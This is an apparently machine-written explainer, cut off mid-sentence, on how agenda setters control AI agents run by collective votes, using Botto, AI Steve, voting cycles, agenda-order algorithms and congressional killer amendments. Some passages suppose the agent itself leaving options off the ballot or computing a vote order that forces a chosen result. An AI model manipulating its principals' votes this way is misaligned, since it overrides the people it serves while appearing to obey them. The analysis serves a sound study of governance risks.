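# Who really controls an AI agent that takes its instructions from collective votes

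## How an AI agent can be run by votes, and where choices are made before the vote

An AI agent is software that carries out tasks with some independence. It breaks a goal into steps, uses tools such as a browser or a bank account, and acts without asking permission each time. Most agents take their instructions from one person or one company, but a group can also share an agent and vote on what it should do. The AI artist Botto, for example, has worked under a weekly vote since 2021.

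When a group directs an agent by voting, somebody has to write the options first, which is an old problem in committees and parliaments. In social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions, the agenda is the set of options put to a vote, together with the order and form in which voters see them. The agenda setter is whoever decides the agenda, which may be the company that operates the agent, a user who drafts a proposal, or the agent itself. The question is how much the agent's actions depend on the voters and how much on the agenda setter.

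### The loop from wish to act

Suppose that three neighbours, Ana, Ben and Chloe, own a house together and share an agent that manages the repair fund. The roof leaks. One round of voting runs like this:

1. Each neighbour has wishes, such as a dry attic or a low bill. These belong to the neighbours alone.
2. Somebody turns the wishes into options, say "do nothing", "patch the roof for €1,000" and "replace it for €10,000". Here the drafter decides. Asking a second roofer drops out of consideration if nobody writes it down.
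3. Somebody fixes the order of the questions and the default, which is what happens if a proposal fails. This usually falls to whoever set up the voting page. The default is often to leave things as they are, but an operator could equally tell the agent to replace the roof unless a majority objects.
4. The neighbours vote, and a rule turns their votes into a result. The voters decide how to vote. The operator has usually chosen the rule, including how much each vote weighs.
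5. The agent interprets the result and acts. "Patch the roof" leaves open which roofer, which materials and which week, and the agent settles all of that.
6. The act raises the next question. The roofer finds rotten beams, and whoever hears of it first (often the agent) decides whether it needs a vote.

Voters act as voters in only one of the six steps, the fourth.

### Botto

The artist Mario Klingemann founded Botto in 2021 with a software collective, a private art collection and a crypto studio, according to Botto's introduction. The software makes images, the community votes on them, and each week the winning image is auctioned as an NFT, a blockchain token that records ownership of a digital work. In 2025 the project took in about $1.84 million from art sales before marketplace fees, by its own team's count. The voters form a DAO (decentralized autonomous organization), an online body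 whose members make decisions by voting, usually with weight proportional to the tokens they hold. Weiss (2026), in *Crypto’s most controversial governance idea is making a comeback*, compares most DAOs to public companies and reports the common complaint that one dominant holder can make such a vote a formality.

Most of the choosing happens before the community sees anything. According to Botto's technical documentation, Botto makes as many as 70,000 images a week at full output, and a program called the taste model picks 350 of them, or one in 200, for the vote. By January 2025, more than four million images had never reached a voter. Fortune (2023) had put the weekly output at 4,000 to 8,000 images, from which the taste model also chose 350. The number of images put to the vote each week has stayed the same, while the number the taste model rejects has grown at least ninefold.

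Voters indirectly influence which images reach the vote, because the taste model that selects them learns from past votes. This makes it very different from a curator with tastes of his own. The training also limits the influence of big holders by giving 500 votes from separate people for an image more weight than 2,000 votes from one person. But the model learns what voters liked among images that earlier selections had let through, and voters cannot bring back a particular image that it left out. Its makers also direct it to include some images unlike those shown before, so that Botto does not settle into a niche too soon. Klingemann, who holds the title of Guardian, is the only person who works on the AI code, and he adjusts how votes feed into the training. Since July 2024 he has also been allowed to add new image models and prompting techniques without a fresh vote, within limits that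 the members approved.

Since July 2025, a slower process has supplied some of the images that voters choose from, at first one sixth of them. According to Botto's *Creative Reasoning*, the software generates a hypothesis, makes an image, critiques it and revises the prompt. A session typically produces no more than ten images. The taste model then selects from these images too.

The 350 new images join about 700 left over from earlier weeks. Under the rules in Botto's *Voting Points (VP)*, the software chooses two images at a time to show a voter, who picks one. Every image starts with a top score. After about ten viewings, its score becomes the share of viewings in which a voter picked it. The software shows an image with a top score 80% of the time, so an image that does badly in its first few appearances gets fewer chances to recover. Voters can get around this through Botto's *Leaderboard*,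 a public ranking they can open at any time to add points to whichever image they like. At the end of the week the image with the most points goes to auction, and the 349 with the fewest drop out.

Few voters get through the whole pool of images. *BIP-98* (Botto Improvement Proposal 98), from May 2026, gave this as the reason for cutting the pool to 512 images. Its ballot page showed 71.9% support about five hours before voting closed (MannyBotto, 2026). The cut would make voting more manageable but leave the taste model's criteria unchanged.

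Other choices have moved from the voters to the software. Botto used to propose ten themes for each creative period of about three months, and the members voted on them. Under a proposal that passed in 2025, Botto drafts three to five themes, ranks them and picks one, which takes effect by default without a members' vote. The members can still override the pick if dissent is overwhelming, and the core team can do so if it sees a risk to the brand. Another 2025 proposal ended the vote on the text that accompanies each work, on the grounds that language models had become reliable enough for Botto to choose the text alone.

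In May 2026 the members approved a test, with no tokens cast against it. Under *BIP-96* (MannyBotto, 2026), for one period Botto chooses an image each week from the 20 with the most points and publishes its reasons, but the voters' winner still goes to auction. If the members later adopt the method permanently, the voters and the agent will swap roles at the last stage, with the voters drawing up a shortlist and the agent choosing from it.

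Changes to these rules go through a separate vote with its own agenda setters. According to Botto's guide, members can draft a proposal, but governance moderators review it for up to 72 hours, suggest changes and give it a number. After a week of discussion, the moderators and the drafter agree on a date and write the summary that voters will read. To pass, a proposal needs two thirds of the token-weighted vote, with at least 500,000 tokens taking part, so an existing rule stays in place even if 60% of the vote is for removing it.

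Token weights give some voters great power, but this differs from power over the agenda. A visitor without tokens gets 100 voting points a week, while a member who has locked up 100,000 tokens for the full week gets 100,000. Botto's *BIP-95* warned that a large enough holder could put every point on one image and settle the week's auction alone, and it proposed a cap of 100,000 points per image from any one account. Members rejected the cap by 62.2% to 37.8% in a ballot where influence also followed token holdings (MannyBotto, 2026). Such a holder would still win by voting, and could vote only for images that the taste model had let through.

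### AI Steve

"AI Steve" stood for the British parliament in Brighton Pavilion in July 2024. The person behind the name was Steve Endacott, an entrepreneur who chaired Neural Voice, the company that supplied the AI. Desmarais reported in *Steve for PM?* that the campaign gave the public two roles. "Creators" would talk to the chatbot and help it develop policies. "Validators" would spend a few minutes a week rating each policy from one to ten, as a check on "daft policies". Only policies with more than 50% support would enter the platform. If elected, Endacott would sit in the House of Commons and vote accordingly.

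On paper this separates the people who write options from the people who approve them. But Neural Voice's software came between them, turning many conversations into a few policies, and The Conversation objected that voters might have no way to understand how it did so. Somebody also has to decide how to convert ratings from one to ten into a level of support, and that choice can determine whether a policy passes. Suppose five validators give a policy 6, 6, 6, 1 and 1. If a 6 counts as support, the policy has 60% and passes. If only ratings of 7 or more count, it has 0% and fails. If the operator takes the average rating, which is 4 out of 10, the policy gets 40% and fails.

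AI Steve came last of eight candidates, with 179 of 52,363 valid votes (0.3%), according to UK Parliament's *Election for the constituency of Brighton Pavilion on 4 July 2024*. The scheme was therefore never used in Parliament. It shows how such a scheme distributes choices, but provides no evidence of how voters and software would have behaved in office.

### When majorities go round in a circle

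Both cases rest on the idea that a majority wants something and that the agent can find out what it is. A majority prefers option A to option B if more than half of the voters like A better than B. An option that beats every other option in such head-to-head votes is a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who studied the matter in the late eighteenth century. If there is a Condorcet winner, it has a strong claim to be what the group wants. Sometimes there is none. Here are the neighbours' rankings of the three instructions that they could give their agent:

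| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Do nothing | Patch | Replace |
| Ben | Patch | Replace | Do nothing |
| Chloe | Replace | Do nothing | Patch |

Ana wants the lowest bill. Ben wants the leak stopped cheaply, but would rather pay for a new roof than live with the leak. Chloe thinks a patch wastes money because the roof has to be replaced anyway. These views are all reasonable, yet Ana and Chloe prefer doing nothing to a patch, Ana and Ben prefer a patch to a replacement, and Ben and Chloe prefer a replacement to doing nothing. Each option therefore loses to another by two votes to one. In a cycle like this, "do what the majority wants" doesn't determine what the agent should do, because whichever option it chooses, two of its three owners would prefer the same alternative.

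Chloe's ranking causes the trouble. When the options are arranged on a line by cost, from nothing through €1,000 to €10,000, Ana likes each option less as the cost rises, Ben likes the middle best, and Chloe likes both ends better than the middle. Preferences are single-peaked if the options lie on a line and each voter likes an option less the further it is, in either direction, from that voter's favourite point. Ana's and Ben's preferences fit this definition, but Chloe's do not.

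If Chloe swaps her last two choices, she ranks replacement first, the patch second and doing nothing third. Ben and Chloe now prefer the patch to doing nothing, and Ana and Ben still prefer it to a replacement, so the patch becomes the Condorcet winner. It is also the favourite of Ben, the median voter, who has half of the other voters on each side of him.

The same thing happens with any odd number of voters who have single-peaked preferences and no ties. Suppose the median voter's favourite option, M, is compared with an option to its right. Every voter whose favourite is M or lies to its left prefers M, because moving right from M takes them further from their favourite. These voters are a majority, so M wins. By the same reasoning in the other direction, M also beats every option to its left. The argument works for any three options on their own, so one of them must beat the other two,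 and the three cannot form a cycle. Longer cycles are also impossible, because without ties, some three of the options in a longer cycle would themselves form a cycle.

Whether this theorem rules out voting cycles depends on what the agent does. A spending limit or a room temperature lies naturally on a line, and most people plausibly have one favourite value and like others less the further they are from it. Botto's thousand-odd images have no such natural order, so the theorem cannot rule out cycles in votes on them, though this does not mean that cycles occur.

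### What it means to control the agent

A framework from 2026 gives a way of writing the problem down. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, treat an AI system as a function *f*. It takes an input *X* and the stated preferences *P*₁ to *P*ₙ of *n* stakeholders, by which they mean everyone whom the system affects, and produces an outcome *Y*:

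*f*(*X*, *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ) = *Y*

Bachmann and colleagues use the example of a chatbot that advises school students on what to study. Its stakeholders are education authorities, parents' associations and eight educational institutions. For any given question, the chatbot is in effect a voting rule that picks one of all possible answers. One can therefore test it like a voting rule, by checking whether it ever gives an answer when everybody prefers another that it could have given, and whether a stakeholder ever does worse by taking part than by staying silent. Since AI systems are too complex for guarantees, Bachmann and colleagues suggest counting how often a system fails such tests. They also warn that a system can treat all stakeholders equally by ignoring them all.

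Bachmann and colleagues deliberately exclude the company that builds the system from the *n* stakeholders, because it ultimately decides what *f* looks like. They would like the public to have a say at many earlier points, from whether to build the system at all to the choice of training data and the values that the system learns. But even at those points, someone has to decide which options people can vote on. For votes on a model's design, they suggest, among other things, letting people choose only among designs powerful enough for the task, and they note that developers can easily use technical requirements to disregard public opinion. They also consider complex voting procedures "typically infeasible" while a system is running, so people would have to vote on general principles instead. Botto can rely on a weekly vote because its one sale a week can wait. For an agent that acts every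 few seconds, a vote on principles leaves a great deal to interpretation, and in the loop above the agent does the interpreting.

To measure the power of the agenda setter, the formula needs two changes. The *P*s have to stand for what people really want, since people can state a view only on the options that somebody puts to them. And the agenda needs a place of its own, *A*:

*f*(*X*, *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ; *A*) = *Y*

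The agenda setter has control over the agent if changing *A* changes *Y* while *X* and all the *P*s stay the same, meaning that the agent acts differently although nobody's wishes have changed. If Botto's published reasons lead a voter to love an image she used to dislike, that is persuasion rather than control of the agenda, because her wishes have changed. A setter who writes the options also has no control if every agenda the setter is allowed to choose would lead to the same act.

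Suppose the neighbours have the same preferences as before, with Chloe's second ranking, so that there is no cycle and the patch beats every other option. An agent that offers all three options and compares them in pairs will patch the roof for €1,000. If it leaves the patch off the ballot, perhaps because it judged the job not worth listing, Ben and Chloe outvote Ana and the agent spends €10,000 on a new roof. Keeping an option from coming to a vote is called gatekeeping. A rule that let any neighbour add an option to the ballot would remove this power, because Ben would put the patch back. A setter's control therefore depends on what the voters want and which agendas the rules allow. To use that control for a particular end, the setter also needs a fair idea of what the voters want.

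## How the order of votes can decide the outcome

Suppose any neighbour can add an option, so nobody can keep the patch off the ballot. Somebody still decides the order of the votes. With Chloe's original ranking, doing nothing beats the patch, the patch beats a replacement, and a replacement beats doing nothing. Whoever sets the order can use this cycle to make any of the three options win.

### Two procedures

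Most parliaments work through a list of options in one of two ways. Under the amendment procedure, members vote on two options, the winner meets the next option on the agenda, and this continues until one option is left. The US Congress and the parliaments of the United Kingdom, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland vote like this, according to Bredereck, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Parliamentary Voting Procedures*. It makes no difference which of the first two options comes first, so the neighbours have three possible agendas:

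| First vote | Winner | Second vote | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing or patch | Do nothing | Do nothing or replace | Replaces the roof |
| Patch or replace | Patch | Patch or do nothing | Nothing |
| Replace or do nothing | Replace | Replace or patch | Patches the roof |

The option that enters last wins each time. The table assumes sincere voters, who back the option they prefer at each vote and ignore later votes. Voters who look ahead can change some of these results.

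Under the successive procedure, which Germany, France, Italy, Spain and many other European countries use, members accept or reject one option at a time. The first option to win a majority is adopted, and voting stops. If members reject every option but one, the remaining option wins.

How a sincere voter would vote is less obvious here, because a "no" leaves several options open. Sincere voting is usually taken to mean accepting an option only if you prefer it to everything still to come. If the neighbours vote first on "do nothing", only Ana accepts it, and the patch then beats a replacement. If they vote first on the patch, only Ben accepts it, and a replacement then beats doing nothing. If they vote first on a replacement, only Chloe accepts it, and doing nothing then beats the patch. So any option can win under this procedure too, and the setter decides which one wins by choosing which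 option goes first.

Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, mentions another reading, on which voters accept anything they prefer to the default. The two readings can lead to opposite results. Take Chloe's second ranking (replace, patch, do nothing), which makes the patch the Condorcet winner:

| Order | Voters accept only their favourite among the remaining options | Voters accept anything better than doing nothing |
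|---|---|---|
| Patch, replace, do nothing | Replace | Patch |
| Replace, patch, do nothing | Patch | Replace |

A majority would rather have the patch, but a setter who wants the €10,000 roof can get it in either case, provided the setter knows how the neighbours understand a "yes". Under the amendment procedure, the setter couldn't get the roof, because the patch would win whatever the order of the votes.

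### Which options can win

With more options, the setter may be unable to make some of them win. The top cycle is the smallest set of options that each beat every option outside the set. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only option in the top cycle. Miller (1977) proved in *Graph-Theoretical Approaches to the Theory of Voting* that, with sincere voters and no ties, an option can win under some order of the amendment procedure exactly when it is in the top cycle.

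Every member of the top cycle beats every outsider. Once the first member enters the voting, it can lose only to another member, so an outsider can't win.

Every member of a top cycle can win because majority preferences form a loop through all the members, unless the cycle has only one. Starting from any member, the setter can therefore list the options so that each beats the next, with the other members first and the outsiders after them. The agenda is this list in reverse order. Each new option beats the one before it, so the setter's chosen option, which enters last, wins.

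An option can belong to the top cycle and still be a bad choice for everybody. Suppose a second roofer offers the same new roof for €12,000, and Chloe again thinks a patch is the worst option.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Do nothing | Patch | Replace for €10,000 | Replace for €12,000 |
| Ben | Patch | Replace for €10,000 | Replace for €12,000 | Do nothing |
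| Chloe | Replace for €10,000 | Replace for €12,000 | Do nothing | Patch |

All three would rather pay €10,000 than €12,000 for the same roof. But Ben and Chloe prefer the expensive roof to doing nothing, which puts the expensive roof in the top cycle. The setter first puts the cheap roof against the patch, and the patch wins. Doing nothing then beats the patch, and the expensive roof beats doing nothing. The agent overpays by €2,000, even though the majority in each of the three votes voted for what it truly preferred. Miller makes this point with four options ranked in the same pattern.

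The neighbours could not discover the problem from the voting record. Four options form six pairs, and the amendment procedure puts only three of those pairs to a vote. Nobody asked the neighbours to choose between the two roofs. Miller points out that the votes under this procedure are never enough to show that a cycle exists.

A setter is unlikely to produce such a result by accident. Since the order of the first two options doesn't matter, there are twelve possible agendas for these four options. Five lead to the patch, three to doing nothing, three to the cheap roof and only one to the expensive roof. Entering late generally helps, and neither of the first two options can win here. But the expensive roof enters last in three agendas and wins only one of them.

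The theorem also assumes that the setter can put any option anywhere in the voting order. Parliaments that use the amendment procedure usually vote on the default last. If the neighbours did the same, three of the twelve agendas would remain. All three would end with the agent doing nothing, because the patch would beat both roofs and then lose to the default.

### Why the successive procedure is easier to control

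Every option in the top cycle can also win under the successive procedure, and sometimes an option outside it can too. In the example with Chloe's second ranking, the €10,000 roof won even though the top cycle contained only the patch.

This happens because an option that comes up early is harder to pass under the successive procedure. Under the amendment procedure, an option meets one rival at a time and can win with a different majority each time, as the patch does here. Under the successive procedure, a single majority has to prefer the patch to both rivals, and only Ben does. A setter can therefore defeat a compromise acceptable to most voters by putting it to a vote while many other options remain. Bredereck and colleagues note that a Condorcet winner is certain to win under the successive procedure only if it is in one of the last two places on the list.

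Barberà and Gerber (2017) found in *Sequential voting and agenda manipulation* that the successive procedure also gives the setter at least as many possible outcomes as the amendment procedure when voters look ahead. But the comparison depends on what a "yes" means. If sincere voters accept anything better than the default, the setter can choose only among the options that beat the default. In the neighbours' original cycle, only replacement beats the default, so it would win in any order.

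### Finding a winning order

Ten options have 3,628,800 possible orders, and twenty have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Whoever sets the order doesn't have to try them all, because Bredereck and colleagues give a fast method for each procedure.

For the successive procedure, the setter builds the agenda from back to front:

1. Put the option that should win in last place.
2. Look for an option that no majority prefers to everything already on the agenda, and put it at the front.
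3. Repeat until every option has a place. If at some point no remaining option qualifies, no order will work.

Suppose the setter wants the €10,000 replacement roof, and Chloe has her second ranking. The setter puts the replacement last. Only Ana prefers doing nothing to the replacement, so the setter can put "do nothing" before it. Only Ben prefers the patch to both other options, so the setter puts the patch first. The neighbours reject the patch, then reject doing nothing, and the agent buys the replacement. If the setter wants the agent to do nothing instead, the method fails immediately, because a majority prefers each of the other options to doing nothing.

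For the amendment procedure, the setter works out which option wins in each pair and finds the top cycle. The setter then traces a loop through the top cycle and reads it backwards, so that the desired option comes last. Options outside the top cycle can go anywhere. The setter needs to know only what the majority prefers in each pair, not how individuals rank the options. Botto already collects choices between pairs of images, though a pool of 1,050 images contains more than half a million pairs.

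With *n* voters and *m* options, the number of steps needed to check whether some voting order produces a chosen result grows in proportion to *n* · *m*² for the successive procedure and *n* · *m*² + *m*³ for the amendment procedure. For 1,000 voters and 1,000 options, an ordinary computer can do the roughly one or two billion simple operations in seconds. An AI agent that runs its own votes could therefore do this calculation before every ballot. It would often find no order that produced the chosen result, since Bredereck and colleagues found that successful control was very rare in real voting data.

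Missing information is a bigger obstacle for the setter than computing time. If the setter knows only part of each voter's ranking, working out whether an option could possibly win is NP-hard under both procedures, even when the order is already fixed. This means that no known method stays fast in every case as the problem grows. Voters therefore gain some protection by keeping their rankings private, but less when there are only a handful of options, because the calculation remains manageable.

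The successive procedure becomes the harder one to manipulate when the setter can't change the order but can add or remove a limited number of options. Yang (2025), in *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners*, showed that under the amendment procedure a computer can quickly find which options to add or remove to get the setter's preferred outcome, or establish that no such options exist. Under the successive procedure this is hard in the worst case, though Yang cautions that computers often solve such problems efficiently in practice.

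### Options that vary on several scales

Many instructions to an agent are numbers, such as a spending limit or a temperature, and the setter can propose any value. Suppose the group is choosing one number and voters' preferences are single-peaked, meaning each voter likes a value less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Then no other value can beat the median voter's favourite in a majority vote. When the group chooses two or more numbers together, an option that no other can beat almost never exists.

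Suppose the neighbours' agent also pays for the garden and heats the stairwell. Ana wants to spend nothing on the garden and keep the stairwell at 15 °C. Ben wants to spend €600 a month and also prefers 15 °C. Chloe wants to spend €300 a month and have 20 °C. Their favourite points are A(0, 0), B(6, 0) and C(3, 5), where the first number is the monthly garden budget in hundreds of euros and the second is degrees above 15 °C. Each neighbour prefers whichever proposal is nearer in a straight line to their favourite point, so €100 matters as much to them as one degree.

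In 1967 the economist Charles Plott worked out when a stable point exists, meaning one that no majority wants to leave. Suppose there is an odd number of voters, all with different favourites, and each prefers outcomes closer to their own favourite. One voter's favourite must then lie at the stable point, and the other voters must form pairs whose favourites lie in exactly opposite directions from it. Any move away from the point takes the outcome further from the favourites of the middle voter and at least one member of each pair. These voters are a majority, so the move fails.

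Plott's theorem applies more generally to a finite number of voters with smooth preferences, provided that at most one voter's favourite lies at the point. The other voters must then pair off so that the two in each pair most want to move in opposite directions. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (1980) extends this to a continuous spread of voters. The share of voters who want to move in any cone of directions must equal the share who want to move in the opposite cone.

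A small change in one voter's preferences can upset such a balance. If Chloe's favourite were (3, 0), halfway between Ana's and Ben's, that point would be stable. If she wanted the stairwell a tenth of a degree warmer, no point would be stable. Ana and Ben would vote to move from her favourite back to (3, 0), which would lose to other proposals.

When voters divide a fixed sum of money and each simply wants a larger share, there is no stable point. Suppose the agent shares out €10,000 among the neighbours Ana, Ben and Chloe. In thousands of euros, Ana and Ben prefer the split (4, 4, 2) to (3, 3, 4). Ben and Chloe prefer (2, 5, 3) to (4, 4, 2). Ana and Chloe then prefer the original split to (2, 5, 3). A majority can outvote any division in this way, because somebody always has money that the other two could take. Miller uses these figures to show that every majority decision about a division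 lies on a cycle of three.

### How far a chain of votes can lead

*Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) proves that if there is no stable point, a chain of majority votes can lead from any point to any other. The theorem assumes at least two scales, voters who judge by distance, and sincere voting. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) replaces the assumption about distance with the much weaker assumptions that preferences are continuous and that no two voters have the same preferences throughout any small region. A chain of votes then links almost any two points, and it can end at a point that every voter likes less than some alternative.

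Norman Schofield's 1978 theorem assumes smooth preferences and gives conditions under which the chain can be a continuous path, so that the setter gets there through tiny changes, each of which a majority supports. Jeffrey Banks later found and corrected mistakes in some of Schofield's proofs.

Three votes are enough to show how such a chain works. The agent starts with a garden budget of €300 and a stairwell at 17 °C, which is the point (3, 2). Ana's distance from it is √(3² + 2²) = √13, or about 3.61. The setter then proposes (0.45, 3.55), which is √(0.45² + 3.55²) = √12.805 from Ana, or about 3.58, so she votes for it. The table gives all the distances:

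| Settings | Ana's distance | Ben's distance | Chloe's distance | Who voted for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2): €300 and 17 °C | 3.61 | 3.61 | 3.00 | Starting point |
| (0.45, 3.55): €45 and 18.55 °C | 3.58 | 6.59 | 2.93 | Ana and Chloe |
| (5.3, 6.5): €530 and 21.5 °C | 8.39 | 6.54 | 2.75 | Ben and Chloe |
| (5.3, −6.4): €530 and 8.6 °C | 8.31 | 6.44 | 11.63 | Ana and Ben |

All three neighbours end up further from their favourite points than they started. Chloe, who wanted the warmest stairwell, voted for two of the three changes, and the stairwell is now at 8.6 °C. In each vote, two neighbours moved less than 0.2 closer to their favourites, while the third moved away by 2.98, then 4.81, then 8.88. A majority vote counts how many people gain from a change but not how much the others lose.

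The setter can find the first proposal by reflecting the current settings, (3, 2), across the line through Ana's and Chloe's favourite points. The reflection, roughly (0.35, 3.59), is exactly as far from each favourite as the current settings are, so Ana and Chloe both prefer a point slightly closer to the line, such as the proposed (0.45, 3.55), to the current settings. The setter can find the next two proposals the same way, using the line through Ben's and Chloe's favourites and then the line through Ana's and Ben's.

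Once the agent has reached (5.3, −6.4), all three neighbours would vote to return to (3, 2). To keep the result, the setter must also be able to end the voting, or at least block another vote on the old settings.

### What the setter needs

Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, list the conditions required for the setter to be all-powerful, most of which McKelvey had recognised. The setter must know everyone's preferences. Voters must also be willing to vote for tiny improvements. Ana, for example, gains no more from the first vote than she would from moving the garden budget €3 closer to zero. If she ignored gains that small, the setter would need a different chain, probably with more steps.

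The setter also needs either voters who vote sincerely or real-time agenda control, which is the ability to choose each proposal after seeing the result of the previous vote. Chloe might not have voted for 21.5 °C if she had known that a proposal for 8.6 °C would follow. The existing settings must also enter the voting first. If the rules put them last, the final vote would be between those settings, (3, 2), and one other point, and (5.3, −6.4) would lose by three votes to nil.

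Finally, the setter needs enough votes. To work out how many, Feld and colleagues use median lines, which have no more than half of the voters' favourite points on either side. The smallest circle that meets every median line is called the yolk. Its centre marks roughly the middle of the electorate, and its radius *r* shows how far the voters are from having a stable point. If there is one, all the median lines pass through it and *r* is zero. From a distance *d*, a setter who makes *k* proposals can get no further from the centre than

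*d* + 2*kr*

For the three neighbours, the yolk is the circle that just fits inside the triangle formed by their favourite points. Its centre is about (3, 1.7) and its radius is 1.7. The starting settings are only 0.3 from the centre, and the three votes move them to distances of 3.2, 5.3 and then 8.4. Since each vote can add at most 3.4 to the distance, the setter would need at least 30 votes to move the settings 100 units from the centre.

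If Chloe's favourite were (3, 0.1), there would still be no stable point, so McKelvey's theorem would still guarantee that a chain of votes exists. But the yolk's radius would be only about 0.05, and a setter who began at the centre would need at least 100 votes to move the settings ten units away. Whether anyone could realistically use the chain therefore depends on the size of the yolk. Feld and colleagues expected the yolk to be small in most electorates, particularly those with many voters. A setter would then have little room to push an agent towards extreme settings without calling very many votes.

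Moving towards the centre is much easier. Feld and colleagues showed that a setter can reach any point closer to the centre than the current one in at most two votes, whatever the size of the yolk. The setter could therefore move the neighbours' agent from (5.3, −6.4) back to any settings within 8.4 units of the centre in at most two votes.

Rules that allow only small changes at each vote make it even harder to move outwards. Feld and colleagues gave an example with a yolk of radius 1 and a limit of 6 units per change. At a distance of 10 from the centre, the limit cuts the furthest possible outward move to less than a third of what it would otherwise be, and at 30 to a tenth. They suspected, but did not prove, that such a limit eventually stops outward movement with two scales but not with three or more. If they were right, it would protect the owners of an agent with two settings better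 than those of an agent with more.

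## How often cycles and order have changed real decisions

The theorems describe what an agenda setter could do with enough information and the right voters. In the 1970s, two people tried this on the flying club they belonged to.

### The flying club

Charles Plott, the economist who had worked out when a stable point exists, and Michael Levine, a law professor, belonged to a large club that had to decide how many aircraft to own and of which types. They recalled in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) that earlier meetings had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, about which members held strong and conflicting opinions. The club would meet once and decide by majority vote. Plott and Levine had preferences of their own and a chance to shape the agenda.

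Three hundred fleets form 44,850 pairs, far too many to vote on in one meeting. Members instead answered a series of questions, and each answer ruled out some of the remaining fleets. Plott and Levine chose the questions and their order so that the answers would lead to a fleet they liked. The members chose such a fleet, and Plott and Levine published an account in a law journal in 1977.

A setter can do this even when there is no cycle. With Chloe's second ranking, if the neighbours first vote on whether to patch the old roof, they end up with the new €10,000 roof, as they did under the successive procedure. If they first vote on whether to spend any money, Ben and Chloe vote yes, and the patch then beats the new roof.

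One meeting can't show what the club would have bought under another agenda, so Plott and Levine went on to test laboratory committees. They set the members' preferences by tying each member's pay to which option won, so they knew everyone's preferences, an advantage most agenda setters lack. Their model assumed that a voter choosing between two groups of options might pick the group that contains her favourite, avoid the group that contains her least favourite, or pick the group that is better on average. Agendas built on this model generally led the committees to the intended option. Plott and Levine concluded that control of the agenda alone can be enough to control a decision in some circumstances, but they did not know how wide that range of circumstances was.

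### The Powell amendment

The political scientist William Riker believed that cycles and manipulation had decided some of the most important votes in American history. He concluded that voting cannot combine citizens' opinions accurately and fairly, and that the most anyone can expect from elections is that they sometimes remove officials from office.

His first big example was a 1956 bill to give federal money for building schools. Adam Clayton Powell, a Democrat from New York, proposed an amendment that would deny the money to states that defied the Supreme Court's rulings against school segregation. On 5 July the House of Representatives adopted the amendment by 225 votes to 192, then rejected the amended bill by 224 to 194. In Riker's account, which Futility Closet's *Addition and Subtraction* (2013) retells for a general audience, the House contained three groups:

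| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | No bill | Amended bill | Original bill |
| Northern Democrats | Amended bill | Original bill | No bill |
| Southern Democrats | Original bill | No bill | Amended bill |

Any two groups could outvote the third. Republicans and northern Democrats preferred the amended bill to the original, Republicans and southern Democrats preferred no bill to the amended one, and both groups of Democrats preferred the original to no bill. These majorities form the same cycle as in the neighbours' first rankings.

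A killer amendment is one that sinks a bill that would otherwise have passed. Finocchiaro and Jenkins, in *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress*, give three conditions for such an amendment. A majority must prefer the original bill to no bill, a majority must prefer the amended bill to the original, and a majority must prefer no bill to the amended one. These majority preferences form a cycle.

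The House never voted on the first condition, because the amended bill had replaced the original. To pass with the same 418 members voting, the original bill would have needed at least 16 more votes than the amended bill got. Riker assumed that southern Democrats would have supplied them. Several scholars doubted this, because many southern Democrats might have opposed federal school aid in any form.

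Before important votes, party managers called whips ask members how they intend to vote. Finocchiaro and Jenkins report that in 2003 Lawrence Evans and colleagues found the whips' counts for the school bill, which showed that enough southern Democrats had said yes, or were leaning that way, for the original bill to pass easily. A member who leans towards yes can still vote no, but the whips recorded members' own answers at the time, so their counts are stronger evidence than a guess based on region and party.

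The other dispute is about why northern Democrats didn't save the school money by voting against Powell's amendment, which they supported. Riker at first attributed the bill's defeat either to a natural cycle or to opponents of school aid who voted for the amendment to sink the bill. He later dropped the natural cycle and argued that northern Democrats could not respond to this tactic because their constituents would not have forgiven a vote against desegregation.

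Gerry Mackie disputed this account in *Democracy Defended* (2003). In the chapter *Assuming irrational actors*, he points out that the same issues came up again in 1957, and that legislators who had supported the desegregation amendment in 1956 now voted against it to protect the school money. So fear of their constituents can't have forced their votes, at least not in both years. The whip counts are compatible with the 1957 vote, because the amendment probably did defeat the bill in 1956, and the members who lost because of it knew how to prevent that a year later.

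Mackie examined every serious claim of a cycle he could find, including Riker's argument that a manipulation of this kind led to the American Civil War. He concluded that almost all were wrong. Many fail because a legislature's records show how members voted on only a few pairs of options, and the researcher assumes the rest of each member's ranking.

In *Other cycles debunked*, Mackie discusses the Revenue Act of 1932. The House had to choose between a sales tax, an income tax and an excise tax, and the political scientist John Blydenburgh claimed that a majority opposed each of them. But a majority had voted for the excise tax. Blydenburgh also used two assumptions to complete the members' rankings. The cycle disappears if one drops the first assumption or applies the second consistently. Bo Bjurulf and Richard Niemi reported three cycles in Scandinavian parliaments, the first over building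 a hospital. They also had to infer some of the rankings.

Mackie shows that these cycles are unproven, but he does not show that they did not exist. Votes under the amendment procedure can never reveal a full cycle, so researchers who accepted only cycles in the voting record would find none in a legislature that votes this way, however common cycles were.

### Counting killer amendments

Scholars pick famous cases because they are striking, so those cases can't show how often something happens. In *“Killer” Amendments in Congress*, Wilkerson (1999) took a more systematic sample of 76 amendments from 1993 to 1996 that were reputed to kill bills. He used archives to trace each amendment's effect on its bill, and compared members' votes with their usual records to see whether they had voted against their own views for tactical reasons. Such votes were extremely rare, and he could not attribute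 any bill's defeat to one of these amendments.

This may partly reflect how he chose the sample. When an amendment has a reputation as a killer, the bill's supporters already know the danger and can vote the amendment down. Finocchiaro and Jenkins instead started with bills that failed. Between 1953 and 2004 the House defeated 134 measures on a recorded final vote, 26 of them after adopting at least one amendment by recorded vote.

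They then narrowed the list in three stages:

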